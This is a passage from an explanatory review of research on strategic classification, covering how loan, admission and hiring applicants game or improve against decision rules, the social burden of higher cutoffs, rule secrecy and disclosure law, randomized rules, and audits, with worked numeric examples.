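How well the strategy-robust bar works depends on how accurately the lender predicts who will game. Suppose each point again costs everyone 0.1, but 60% of applicants never game. A bar at 60 gives the wrong decision to 4% of applicants, all of them bad borrowers who gamed their way in. Raising the bar to 70 keeps them out but wrongly rejects 6% of applicants, all of them good borrowers who didn't game. A lender that sets the bar at 70 because it expects everyone to game therefore makes more mistakes and turns away 15% of its good borrowers.

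Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt prove a general version of this for rules with one score. They consider every model of behaviour in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the bar never causes anyone to lose their place. Among these models, the one in which everyone plays a best response leads the institution to set the highest bar, which imposes the greatest social burden. They argue that institutions should not choose the most harmful of several plausible assumptions.

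In one proposed model, applicants misjudge the bar by random amounts, so some do more than they need to and others fall short. In simulations with 100,000 applicants, the best bar and the social burden both fell as these errors grew.

Some evidence suggests that people respond imperfectly. In the Kenyan experiment, participants' responses varied widely even when they could see the formula. Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite a study of restaurant ratings on Yelp, which rounds averages to the nearest half star. Restaurants had a reason to buy just enough fake reviews to get the next half star, but the researchers found no significant jump in the ratings at the rounding points. However, they could have found the same result if few restaurants bought reviews at all.

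### People who never apply

Some people respond to a demanding rule by not applying. Milli and colleagues point to research on high-achieving students from low-income families in the United States. Many of these students don't apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make them cheaper than the colleges they choose. The reason seems to be a lack of information.

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who can't change their features but can decide whether to apply. Those who pass a screening model pay a cost and gain 1 if they turn out to be qualified. Applicants don't know whether they are qualified, but they know, among people in their own group who pass, what share are. If the cost is 0.7, members of a group apply only if this share is at least 70%.

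The institution's accuracy depends only on the people who apply, so the institution can raise it by discouraging groups whose members are hard to judge. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the share of qualified people in every group is below the cost of applying, only one group applies under the most accurate rule. This result requires a model that can adjust scores separately for each group.

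They tested this on real records with simulated decisions about whether to apply, using a cost of 0.7:

| Model | Accuracy, census records | Racial groups applying, out of 4 | Accuracy, bank records | Occupations applying, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores who will apply | 85.2% | 3.0 | 80.9% | 5.4 |
| Anticipates who will apply | 91.1% | 1.1 | 90.1% | 1.8 |
| Anticipates, without using group membership | 86.0% | 2.5 | 87.9% | 6.7 |

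The second model drove groups away because that made it more accurate on the people who remained, though nobody had instructed it to exclude anyone. Removing group membership from the features helped a lot at this cost, but at a cost of 0.8 only about one group in each dataset still applied.

Horowitz and colleagues also consider requiring equal acceptance rates. This stops the institution from choosing which group to keep, because groups with a larger share of qualified people always apply before those with a smaller share. But it doesn't guarantee that many groups apply. In the census experiment, the average number of groups applying fell to 0.6, so in some runs nobody applied.

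Subsidies work better here than in Hu and colleagues' model. If the subsidy brings a group's cost below its share of qualified people, the group will apply wherever the institution sets its bar. This holds as long as people who score above the bar are at least as likely to be qualified as those who score exactly at it.

### What defenders of a higher bar can reply

When places are limited, competition raises the bar even if the institution ignores gaming, so qualified applicants still bear a burden. When the lender could fund only 40% of applicants, for example, the bar rose to 67.5, which put a burden of 0.141 on good borrowers in B. An institution can choose between a low bar with no burden and a high bar with a large one only if it can accept everyone who passes.

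A lenient rule can also hurt the people it accepts. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a loan can do long-term harm to someone who goes on to default, which is one reason they leave unqualified applicants out of their measure of social burden.

The measure also counts spending that never happens. With the bar at 70, a good borrower in B who starts at 60 would need to spend 2 to get a loan worth 1. This borrower stays at 60 and loses 1, but the measured burden is 2. Capping each person's loss at the value of the loan reduces the average loss for good borrowers in B from 0.25 to 0.188 and halves the gap between the groups. As the bar rises above 70, the capped gap stops growing, while the official social gap continues to rise.

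Milli and colleagues prefer the social burden because it doesn't depend on how people behave, and they doubt that real applicants respond optimally. Their main theorem holds for either measure, but their theorem that the gap always grows with the bar holds only for the social burden.

Finally, the institution can limit gaming without trying to prevent all of it. Milli and colleagues show that any bar between the non-strategic and the strategy-robust one is a reasonable compromise, and they expect the right choice to lie between the two in most cases. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid agency would not want people in need to struggle to prove their need, but it also can't afford to spend its budget on people who have gamed the rule.

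They also suggest raising the bar gradually, since applicants take time to learn how a new rule works. For example, self-published romance authors used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A lender that sets the bar near 60 and raises it as gaming spreads would not burden good borrowers because of a problem that doesn't exist yet.

### Rules that take the burden into account

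Recent work tries to reduce the burden while training the model. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, study systems that tell rejected people what to change. They split the burden on a group into two parts:

social burden = share of qualified people rejected at first × average cost for those people to get in.

A common fairness check compares only the average burden on rejected people in each group, so two groups can appear equal even if a model rejects 100 people from one and 1,000 from the other. Barrainkua and colleagues' training method gives more weight to qualified people who face a high burden, and it doesn't require data on group membership. On real datasets, it lowered the burden in every group without reducing overall accuracy.

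This doesn't contradict the theorem from Milli and colleagues, because accuracy here refers to the first decisions, before anyone responds. The method reduces the burden caused by an ordinary model's mistakes, but an institution that also wants to stop gaming still faces the trade-off.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, object that a fixed bar treats nearly identical people very differently. If the bar is at 70 and each extra point takes every applicant 0.1 units of effort, an applicant at 60 spends 1 unit to reach it. An applicant at 59 would need 1.1 units, which is more than acceptance is worth, so they make no effort and are rejected. Zuo and Khalili prove that every fixed bar that keeps anyone out creates a jump like this, and propose setting the bar at random.

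Suppose the lender draws a bar at random between 65 and 75 for each applicant, who then responds to it. The applicant at 60 now pays 0.375 on average and the applicant at 59 pays 0.32. Accuracy falls from 100% to 97.5%. Fairness improves less than these costs suggest, because under the fixed bar the applicant at 60 paid 1 for a loan worth 1 and ended up no better off than the applicant at 59. The random bar can also give two identical applicants different decisions.

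All these calculations assume fixed costs, but people often buy help from sellers who can change their prices. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) models a market in which the price of changing a feature depends on the rule. For example, if an employer gives more weight to a certificate, more people will want it and course providers may charge more. An institution that estimates the burden from current prices could therefore underestimate it.

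Another approach is to tell applicants less. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) consider institutions that publish several possible rules and commit to using one of them. A software company might announce that its interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. Applicants who are good at both don't need to prepare, while the others have to prepare for both to be sure of passing.

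If the existing rules stay the same, adding another possible rule can only increase the burden on applicants, because cautious ones try to satisfy all of them. But the extra rules also discourage gaming, so the institution can make the real rule more lenient. In one simulation, strategic accuracy was 88.4% with a single known rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. In another, the social burden first fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that a regulator could aim for a middle level of ambiguity. Their results assume that applicants make an effort only if it guarantees acceptance, but applicants who are willing to gamble might prepare for only one of the possible rules.

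## Keeping the rule secret or publishing it

Most institutions keep their rules secret, and many say applicants would otherwise game them. Secrecy is appealing in the loan example because, if no applicant could respond to the rule, the lender could leave its bar at 60, lend to exactly the people who would repay, and spare good borrowers from having to reach 70. No published bar achieves all of this.

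Applicants who can't read a rule can still guess at it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit score whose secret formula campaigners tried to reconstruct from data donated by the public. The effect of secrecy depends on what applicants believe about the rule.

### When applicants guess from other people's results

Suppose the lender uses the strategy-robust bar of 70 but doesn't publish it. Every applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points, and they all make the same guess about the bar.

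| Applicants' guess | Good borrowers who start between 60 and 70 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | All stop short of 70 and lose the loan | 10% |
| 70 | All reach 70 and get the loan | None |
| 72 | Those from 62 up get the loan, the rest give up | 2% |
| 75 | Those from 65 up get the loan, the rest give up | 5% |

If applicants guess that the bar is two points lower than it is, their guess causes as many mistakes as publishing a bar of 60 would. A guess of 69.9 would be just as bad, because applicants raise their scores only as far as they think they must.

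Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as

error when applicants respond to their guess − error when they respond to the true rule.

The analysis assumes that the institution has chosen a strategy-robust rule and expects applicants to guess it well enough. Each applicant sees the features of some past applicants and the decisions they received, and fits a model to this data.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that whenever secrecy changes a decision, it turns an acceptance into a rejection. Some of these rejections correct mistakes the published rule would make, and the rest are new mistakes. Because secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published rule would make, it lowers accuracy whenever the share of changed decisions is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

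In a simulation with one feature, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants saw only a few examples. The difference fell to about 30 points and levelled off once they saw 100, although their guesses about the rule were almost right by then. The setup was harsh, because about 95% of qualified people had to raise their feature to pass.

The researchers also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. The loss from secrecy was about 9 points when simulated applicants saw few examples, and about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants missed out on a loan that they would have got under a published rule. The study counted applicants as creditworthy if Prosper's own risk score for them was good, because it did not use repayment records.

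These results count against combining a raised bar with secrecy, but they don't show that secrecy always fails. If the lender kept its bar at 60 and applicants guessed 58, those who gamed would stop at 58 and the lender would make no mistakes. In the Kenyan experiment, the error was about 9% higher with a published robust rule than with a secret standard rule. But *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by publishing its algorithm.

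### When applicants go by past rules

Colleges often publish the cutoffs from earlier years, so applicants may know the old rules but not the current one. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study an institution that judges applicants one at a time and updates its rule as it learns. They assume that applicants respond to a weighted average of all past rules, with each rule counting γ times as much as the one after it. If γ is 0.9, the latest rule gets about 10% of the weight.

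Ignoring logarithmic factors, the most mistakes that the institution might make is higher than under a published rule by a factor of up to

k / (1 − γ),

where k is the largest number of starting points from which applicants can reach the same set of features. If k is 5 and γ is 0.9, the factor is 50.

Hiding the rule causes two problems. First, applicants who don't know the rule may change their features even when they have no chance of passing, and the institution then can't tell what their original features were. If they knew the rule and couldn't pass, they would leave their features unchanged, and the institution would learn the true ones. Second, applicants with long memories keep responding to old rules after the institution has adopted new ones.

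Shao and colleagues prove that neither factor can be avoided in general, at least for institutions that don't randomize. Their bounds describe the worst possible sequence of applicants, so a typical lender would probably lose much less. The proof also assumes that some rule would judge everyone correctly after gaming. An institution that always used this rule would make no mistakes even if it kept the rule secret, because applicants could infer the current rule exactly from past ones. Secrecy therefore hurts institutions that keep changing the rule they hide, as in the "industry approach" of secrecy and regular retraining.

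### When applicants get a noisy hint

Credit scoring companies tell people roughly what matters but not the exact formula. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models such information as the rule's true weights plus random noise, and examines how the amount of noise affects two groups when one can change its features more easily than the other.

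Their model is easiest to follow with one feature. The feature has a weight of θ in the score, and changing it by d costs ½ad², where a is larger for the disadvantaged group. An applicant who believes that the weight is b changes the feature by b/a. The average benefit minus cost is then

net gain = (θ² − average squared error of b) / 2a.

Applicants in both groups do best when they know the rule exactly. Because *a* is smaller for the advantaged group, its members gain more from accurate beliefs about the rule and lose more from inaccurate ones.

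Some applicants may assume the hint is accurate. If it is noisy enough, their changes leave them worse off, and the advantaged group loses more because its members make larger changes. The difference between the groups can then grow without limit.

Avasarala and colleagues also consider Bayesian applicants, who start with a guess and use the hint to adjust it, based on how reliable they think each is. Suppose the true weight is 1 and everyone's first guess is 0.5, with an assumed variance of 1. Let a be 1 for the advantaged group and 2 for the disadvantaged group.

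| What applicants learn | Average squared error of belief | Advantaged group's net gain | Disadvantaged group's net gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A hint with noise of variance 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The gap is smallest at the intermediate level of transparency because applicants' beliefs are least accurate there. Their first guess is better than they realize, so they give the hint too much weight. Both groups are worse off than they would be with the exact rule or no information.

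In the one-feature version, the gap is smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure only if the variance applicants attach to their first guess is more than twice that guess's actual squared error. Otherwise, the gap keeps shrinking as the institution reveals less.

This is a weak argument for telling applicants only part of the rule, because partial disclosure narrows the gap by leading both groups to waste effort. The model also leaves out accuracy and has no cutoff, so it doesn't account for applicants who lose a loan by stopping just short of one.

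### When the institution is deliberately vague

Hikri and Rosenfeld propose that an institution publish several possible rules. They assume that applicants have no idea how likely each rule is and so try to satisfy them all.

Suppose the real bar is 60 and the lender truthfully says only that it is somewhere from 60 to 70. Cautious applicants aim for 70. Those who start below 60 can't reach it and stay where they are, so the lender makes no mistakes. Good borrowers between 60 and 70 go to as much trouble to raise their scores as they would if the lender had published a bar of 70. But those who never game still get a loan, which they wouldn't under that published bar. However, an applicant at 52 who is willing to gamble could move to 60 and get a loan.

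An institution that could be as vague as it liked about its rule could stop all gaming by saying that it will use either its real rule or the exact opposite. Nobody could then be sure of passing, so cautious applicants would not try to game the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore assume that a regulator limits how vague an institution can be.

They also tested vagueness on employment records from Alabama, with simulated responses. When they trained a rule for full openness and made it vague afterwards, accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than chance. When they chose the rule and the range of possible rules together, accuracy rose with the amount of vagueness allowed, then levelled off. An institution that wants to withhold information therefore has to plan for that when designing the rule.

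### Who learns a secret rule first

When a rule is secret, some people still know more about it than others. In Colombia, municipal officials had the poverty formula and could change families' answers to suit it. A paid adviser who sees the decisions on hundreds of applications can probably work out a rule long before someone who applies once.

Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to simulate applicants who learn from friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have got a loan without changing anything. But all but one of her contacts had been refused, so she formed a wrong idea of the rule, changed her features and was refused too. Another applicant, who had few contacts, could have made the change she needed but wrongly believed that it was out of reach. These two examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

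Unequal knowledge does the most harm when places are limited, because people who know how to game the rule can take places from better-qualified people who don't. Unequal costs can have the same effect.

Publishing the rule removes differences in knowledge but not in costs. In an example from Avasarala and colleagues, salaried applicants and gig workers may each understand only the part of a lending rule that concerns their own kind of income. Full disclosure closes the gap between the two groups if their costs are the same, but it can widen the gap if their costs differ, particularly when the group with lower costs previously knew less about the rule.

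### The legal debate over gaming

In law, the question is whether the risk of gaming justifies withholding information from people who want to understand or challenge a decision. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) argues that most discussion of automated decisions wrongly assumes a static world. In their account, people game an algorithm, its designers respond, and the law encourages or discourages both sides' moves, often without a clear policy.

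Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, take up the four gaming strategies that Bambauer and Zarsky identify:

- avoidance, such as driving drunk on roads without checkpoints;
- altered conduct, such as a drug smuggler buying a plane ticket early because last-minute purchases look suspicious;
- altered input, such as lying about education on a résumé;
- obfuscation, such as a smuggling ring sending many innocent travellers who fit the profile, to overwhelm the inspectors.

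Cofone and Strandburg argue that the only realistic way for applicants to game a model is usually to change their behavior. People who want a loan or a job can't avoid the decision, and institutions can check much of what applicants tell them against other records. Changing behavior works only if a feature is loosely connected to what the institution cares about, it is practical for applicants to change, and they understand how the model combines it with other features.

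They conclude that institutions can safely disclose a good deal. For example, a parole board could reveal that its model predicts rearrest, an imperfect measure of whether someone will commit a violent crime. Prisoners can't change what the model predicts, but they and the public could question the choice. An employer could also admit that it prefers tall people for stacking shelves. Short applicants can't become taller, but they could point out that they are better at reaching the low shelves.

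This argument for disclosing fixed features and the predicted outcome is convincing. Cofone and Strandburg are less persuasive when they play down the risk of false information, given the hidden televisions in Indonesia and the altered answers in Colombia. They also argue that complex models are hard to game because applicants would have to coordinate changes to many features, but that protection is weaker now that applicants can get help from AI.

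Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that automating decisions makes gaming more serious in some ways. An interviewer may notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit and stop giving credit for it, while a model keeps rewarding the same features until someone changes it. A single model may also replace many human decision makers, so one successful trick can affect all the decisions they used to make.

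### What institutions have to disclose

In the European Union, keeping the rule completely secret is often illegal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

The main ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little more than that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was good.

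The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her score. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, and the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

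A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Applicants can also use the kind of explanation that the court suggested to game the rule. A lender that tells an applicant "you scored 62, and 70 would have been enough" has revealed its cutoff. When a model uses many features, one explanation reveals less, but an adviser could combine explanations from many clients. An institution that has to give such explanations therefore can't rely on its rule staying secret.

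American lenders also have to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Saying that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. This gives applicants less help than the explanation suggested by the European court, both with gaming the model and with improving their creditworthiness.

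The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and public benefits. Developers will have to give institutions information about how these systems work and how accurate they are. Institutions will have to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

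### Leaving part of the decision to chance

An institution can also publish its rule but make some decisions at random, so that applicants are still unsure of the result. Braverman and Garg (2020) study this in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*.

Suppose the lender accepts everyone with a score of 65 or above and nobody below 55. In between, it holds a draw, with

chance of acceptance = (score − 55) / 10.

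Each extra point raises an applicant's chance by 0.1 and costs 0.1, so nobody gains by gaming. With the random bar that Zuo and Khalili propose, applicants instead learn where the bar is before they respond.

| Published rule | Strategic accuracy | Good borrowers' spending, averaged over all applicants | Accuracy minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at 60 | 90% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Bar at 70 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
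| Draw between 55 and 65 | 97.5% | 0 | 0.975 |

Braverman and Garg use the measure in the last column, and they show that an institution needs random decisions to maximize it. The draw also treats groups with different costs alike. If each point costs members of group B 0.2 instead of 0.1, they have even less reason to game, and everyone with the same original score still has the same chance of approval. The lender makes mistakes in 2.5% of cases, the same rate as with the best fixed bar for these two groups.

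Braverman and Garg point out that such a random rule is unstable. Since nobody games it, the lender would see from its records that a fixed bar at 60 makes no mistakes. If the lender switched to that bar, gaming would start again. Because it is hard to hold an institution to a random rule, they suggest that policymakers could make the features noisier instead.

Repeated applications also weaken the draw. A bad borrower with a score of 57 has a 20% chance of getting a loan from one lender, but a 67% chance of getting at least one after applying to five lenders that each hold their own draw.

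Some people will object that chance is arbitrary. A borrower with a score of 62 who would repay and has done nothing wrong still has a 30% chance of refusal. The lender could truthfully explain only that the score was in the range for the draw and the applicant was unlucky. A partial lottery limits this problem by using chance only for borderline cases, but well-qualified people may still resent it if the range is wide. The Netherlands long used a lottery to admit medical students, with better odds for those with higher grades. After a student with nearly perfect marks repeatedly lost the draw in the 1990s, the government let students with the highest grades skip it.

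## Rewarding real improvement, and whether gaming is wrong

Applicants' responses to a decision rule can be useful, although higher cutoffs, secrecy and lotteries are all ways of containing them. A borrower who pays off debts to get a loan becomes a safer borrower, and a rule whose decisions nobody could influence would give people no reason to do this. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, therefore look for rules under which the useful response is also the applicant's best option.

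### Which kinds of effort a rule can reward

In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort between several activities, and the institution sees only the resulting features. Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, while cheating on the test or copying the homework raises only one.

Suppose the student has ten hours. Each hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, each hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and each hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but the teacher can still make studying the best choice.

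| Weight on test | Weight on homework | Grade from ten hours of studying | Grade from ten hours of cheating | Grade from ten hours of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 80% | 20 | 6 | 24 |

Studying wins as long as neither weight is above two thirds, because it counts twice and each trick counts once.

No weights would work if the tricks were good enough. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each, get the same marks and have 0.2 hours left over. The teacher can get the student to spend all ten hours studying exactly when

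(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1,

where all the points are per hour. The sum is 4/3 in the table and 4/5 with the better tricks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a similar result for any number of activities and features. They also show that if some rule that rewards higher marks can induce a particular mix of effort, a weighted sum can too. A more complex model therefore gives an institution no extra power to encourage useful work in this setting. The result assumes that the institution knows how much each activity raises each feature, and that people want the highest possible score, though many applicants only need to reach a threshold.

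### Finding out what causes the outcome

The teacher in the example knows that studying produces learning, but institutions often know only that a feature is correlated with good outcomes. Miller and colleagues prove that knowing the correlation is not enough to design a rule that makes people improve.

No method can always find a rule that encourages improvement, or report that none exists, using only past records and the costs of changing each feature. If one could, a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects could use it to test whether contributing makes people better engineers. If contributions were the only thing applicants could change, the method would find a rule if contributing made them better and report none if it didn't. Repeating this for other pairs of related facts would reveal which one causes the other. Past records alone generally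 can't reveal that, so the method would need extra knowledge.

Miller and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the task impossible. The company could, for example, pay a random half of a group of programmers to contribute and later test everyone's skills. But relying on plausible guesses is risky. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality doesn't make workers more productive, though it sounds as if it would.

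A rule can sometimes encourage real improvement without using its causes directly. An exam mark doesn't make anyone more knowledgeable, but a rule based on it still encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows what an institution can gain from knowing which features cause the outcome it cares about. In the paper's loan example, a higher income helps people repay, while education may be correlated with repayment only because both depend on family circumstances. In that case, a lender that rewards education encourages people to get qualifications that don't help them repay.

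Suppose everyone with an income score of 70 or above repays, everyone below 50 defaults, and repayment for those in between depends on family support that the lender can't see. The lender looks only at income and sets its bar at 70. If applicants can raise their score by up to 20 points through real improvement, everyone who starts at 50 or above can reach the bar and repay, and the lender makes no mistakes. If they can improve further, more people get loans, and they repay too. If applicants were gaming the score instead, being able to add more points would force the lender to raise its bar again.

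Góis and colleagues prove that a rule like this exists if hidden circumstances matter only within a limited range and applicants can move above it. If applicants could move up only 10 points, those between 50 and 60 would stay where they are, and the lender would reject some who would have repaid.

If hidden circumstances affect everyone's chances, no rule is guaranteed to avoid mistakes. When applicants respond to a model, the error in its predicted probabilities still stays within a fixed limit if the model uses only causes of the outcome, a limit that doesn't hold if it uses every feature. But the other features also help predict the outcome, so a lender whose applicants rarely respond would lose accuracy by dropping them.

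### Applicants who can either game or improve

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model applicants who choose between gaming, which takes less effort, and improvement, which tends to raise a score more.

For example, suppose a loan is worth 1 to each applicant. Gaming costs 0.2 and adds either 10 or 20 points with equal probability. Improving costs 0.3, adds 30 points and enables the applicant to repay. Applicants who start at 60 or above can already repay.

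| Original score | Response to a bar at 60 | Response to a bar at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | Improve | Do nothing |
| 40 to 50 | Improve | Improve |
| 50 to 60 | Game, then default | Improve |
| 60 to 70 | Already pass | Game |

People just below the cutoff choose gaming because it is certain to work and is easier than improving. If the lender raises the cutoff to 70, applicants between 50 and 60 can no longer rely on gaming, so they improve, and the lender makes no mistakes. But good borrowers between 60 and 70 now have to game the model to get a loan, and applicants between 30 and 40 give up.

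Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a similar pattern holds under certain assumptions about scores and costs. An institution that anticipates these responses sets a higher bar, so fewer unqualified people game and more qualified people do. More people in both groups also improve, unless improvement costs too much, in which case everyone who responds does so by gaming. In the example above, however, the higher bar changes who improves but not how many, because scores are evenly spread.

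They also ran simulations based on American credit scores. They assumed, from published estimates, that gaming, such as paying to be listed on a stranger's credit account, adds 7 to 45 points for about $300, and that real improvement, such as repaying a loan designed to build credit, adds 45 to 85 points for about $390. When the lender anticipated how applicants would respond, unqualified applicants generally gamed less and improved more.

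The size of this effect is doubtful. When applicants improve, the simulation adds 0.45 to 0.85 to scores that run from 0 to 1. Ordinary American credit scores run from 300 to 850, so a real gain of 45 to 85 points is only about 8% to 15% of the range. The simulation exaggerates the gains from gaming in the same way.

The estimates help explain why people might choose the more expensive option. Using the middle of each range, improvement costs $6 a point and gaming about $12. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an institution can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. If gaming a credit score cost half as much, it would be slightly cheaper per point than improvement. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a longer-term incentive, in which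 people move up or down between levels.

Fairness constraints can weaken the incentive to improve. If a lender lowers its approval threshold for a disadvantaged group to equalize acceptance rates, fewer people in that group need to improve to be approved. In simulations by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, this weakened Black applicants' incentive to improve when the lender ignored gaming. A lender that anticipated how applicants would respond needed to lower the threshold only modestly, and more Black applicants became qualified. However, the model assumes that improving is equally hard for both groups, so it doesn't cover people for whom it is unusually hard.

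### Learning a rule when applicants may improve

A lender that doesn't know what causes the outcomes could assume that the relationship between features and outcomes will stay the same when people change their features. Shrivastava and colleagues made this assumption and trained a linear rule to be accurate after applicants respond to it. They compared it with an ordinary rule and with one that treats every response as gaming. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions after simulated responses.

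| Records | Ordinary rule | Rule that expects only gaming | Rule that expects improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Home-equity credit | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| Law students | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% |
| ACS Income (census data) | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% |

On the ACS Income records, 2,310 unqualified people improved under the new rule, compared with 725 under the rule that expects only gaming.

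Shrivastava and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the best rule for pure gaming is never less accurate than the best non-strategic rule when people actually improve. They recommend the gaming rule to institutions that can't estimate how people's outcomes will change. The law-school result shows that this guarantee may not hold for the rules an institution trains in practice. When training the two older rules on the law-student and Adult records, the researchers gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which may explain part of the difference.

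These results depend largely on the assumption, which implies that anyone who acquires the features of people who repay becomes equally likely to repay. The researchers simulated the new outcomes on that basis, so the experiments show that the method works if changes in features bring real improvement. If a lender's applicants merely opened more credit cards, more of them would default than the method predicts.

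Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, gives a reason to be strict in doubtful cases. Someone who is wrongly rejected may still improve and get in, but a rule that is too lenient lets people stop improving before they are qualified. In her experiments, cautious rules made fewer mistakes, but too much caution reduced the institution's overall benefit by turning away too many qualified people.

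### When improvement is out of reach

People won't improve to meet a standard they can't reach. Naggita studies where to set targets when people aim for the nearest one within reach. Suppose everyone can improve by up to 10 points and the only target is 70. A person at 61 improves by nine points, and a person at 55 does nothing. Adding a second target at 62, perhaps for a smaller loan, leads the person at 55 to improve by seven points, but the person at 61 now stops after one. An extra target can reduce total improvement, in this case from nine points to eight, and targets that suit two groups separately can work badly when the institution combines them.

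Applicants also need to know what would help. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who may not fully understand the rule or which features cause the outcome. They may work hard on something that makes no difference. Some causes, such as low local wages, are beyond an applicant's control. For people in this position, a rule that rewards improvement has the same effect as a higher threshold.

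Stricter rules can still benefit applicants as a group, because getting a loan and defaulting on it can leave someone worse off than being refused. Suppose a lender starts to anticipate responses, with these results:

- 20 applicants who would have gamed and defaulted improve and repay;
- 10 applicants who would have gamed and defaulted don't get loans;
- 5 good borrowers lose their loans;
- applicants spend an extra 6 loans' worth of effort in total.

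The applicants lose 15 loans and spend effort worth another 6, but avoid 30 defaults. By the condition that Góis and colleagues derive, they gain on average if a default harms the borrower by more than 21/30, or 0.7, of the value of a loan. The five good borrowers who lost their loans are still worse off.

### Audits and verification

Institutions can also make gaming riskier without making improvement harder, by checking what applicants report. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, model unqualified applicants who either cheat, for example by hiring someone to sit an exam, or try to improve. The institution catches a share ε of cheats and rejects them. Attempts to improve succeed with probability q.

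Let p be the chance that someone with a qualified person's features passes, and r the chance for someone who tried to improve and failed. Applicants cheat if

(1 − q)(p − r) − εp ≥ cost of cheating − cost of improving.

The left side is how much more likely applicants are to be accepted if they cheat than if they try to improve. With q = 0.5, p = 0.8 and r = 0.4, it equals 0.2 − 0.8ε. If cheating costs 0.1 less than improving, the institution has to catch more than three in eight cheats to make improvement the better choice. If those caught also faced a penalty as large as the value of acceptance, catching just over one in six would be enough.

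Raising the bar can work against these checks. Xie and colleagues prove that if q + ε is at least 1, a higher bar always makes unqualified applicants more likely to cheat. When the bar is very high, neither cheating nor improving is likely to work, so improving loses its advantage. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, a higher bar instead reduces cheating by unqualified people. This is partly because applicants in that model know their scores, so those far below the bar can see that gaming won't work. Applicants in Xie and colleagues' model don't know their exact scores when they decide.

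The formula leaves out the cost of checks and assumes they never flag an honest person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants cheat, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The institution flags 45 cheats and 19 honest people, so about three in ten of the people it flags did nothing wrong.

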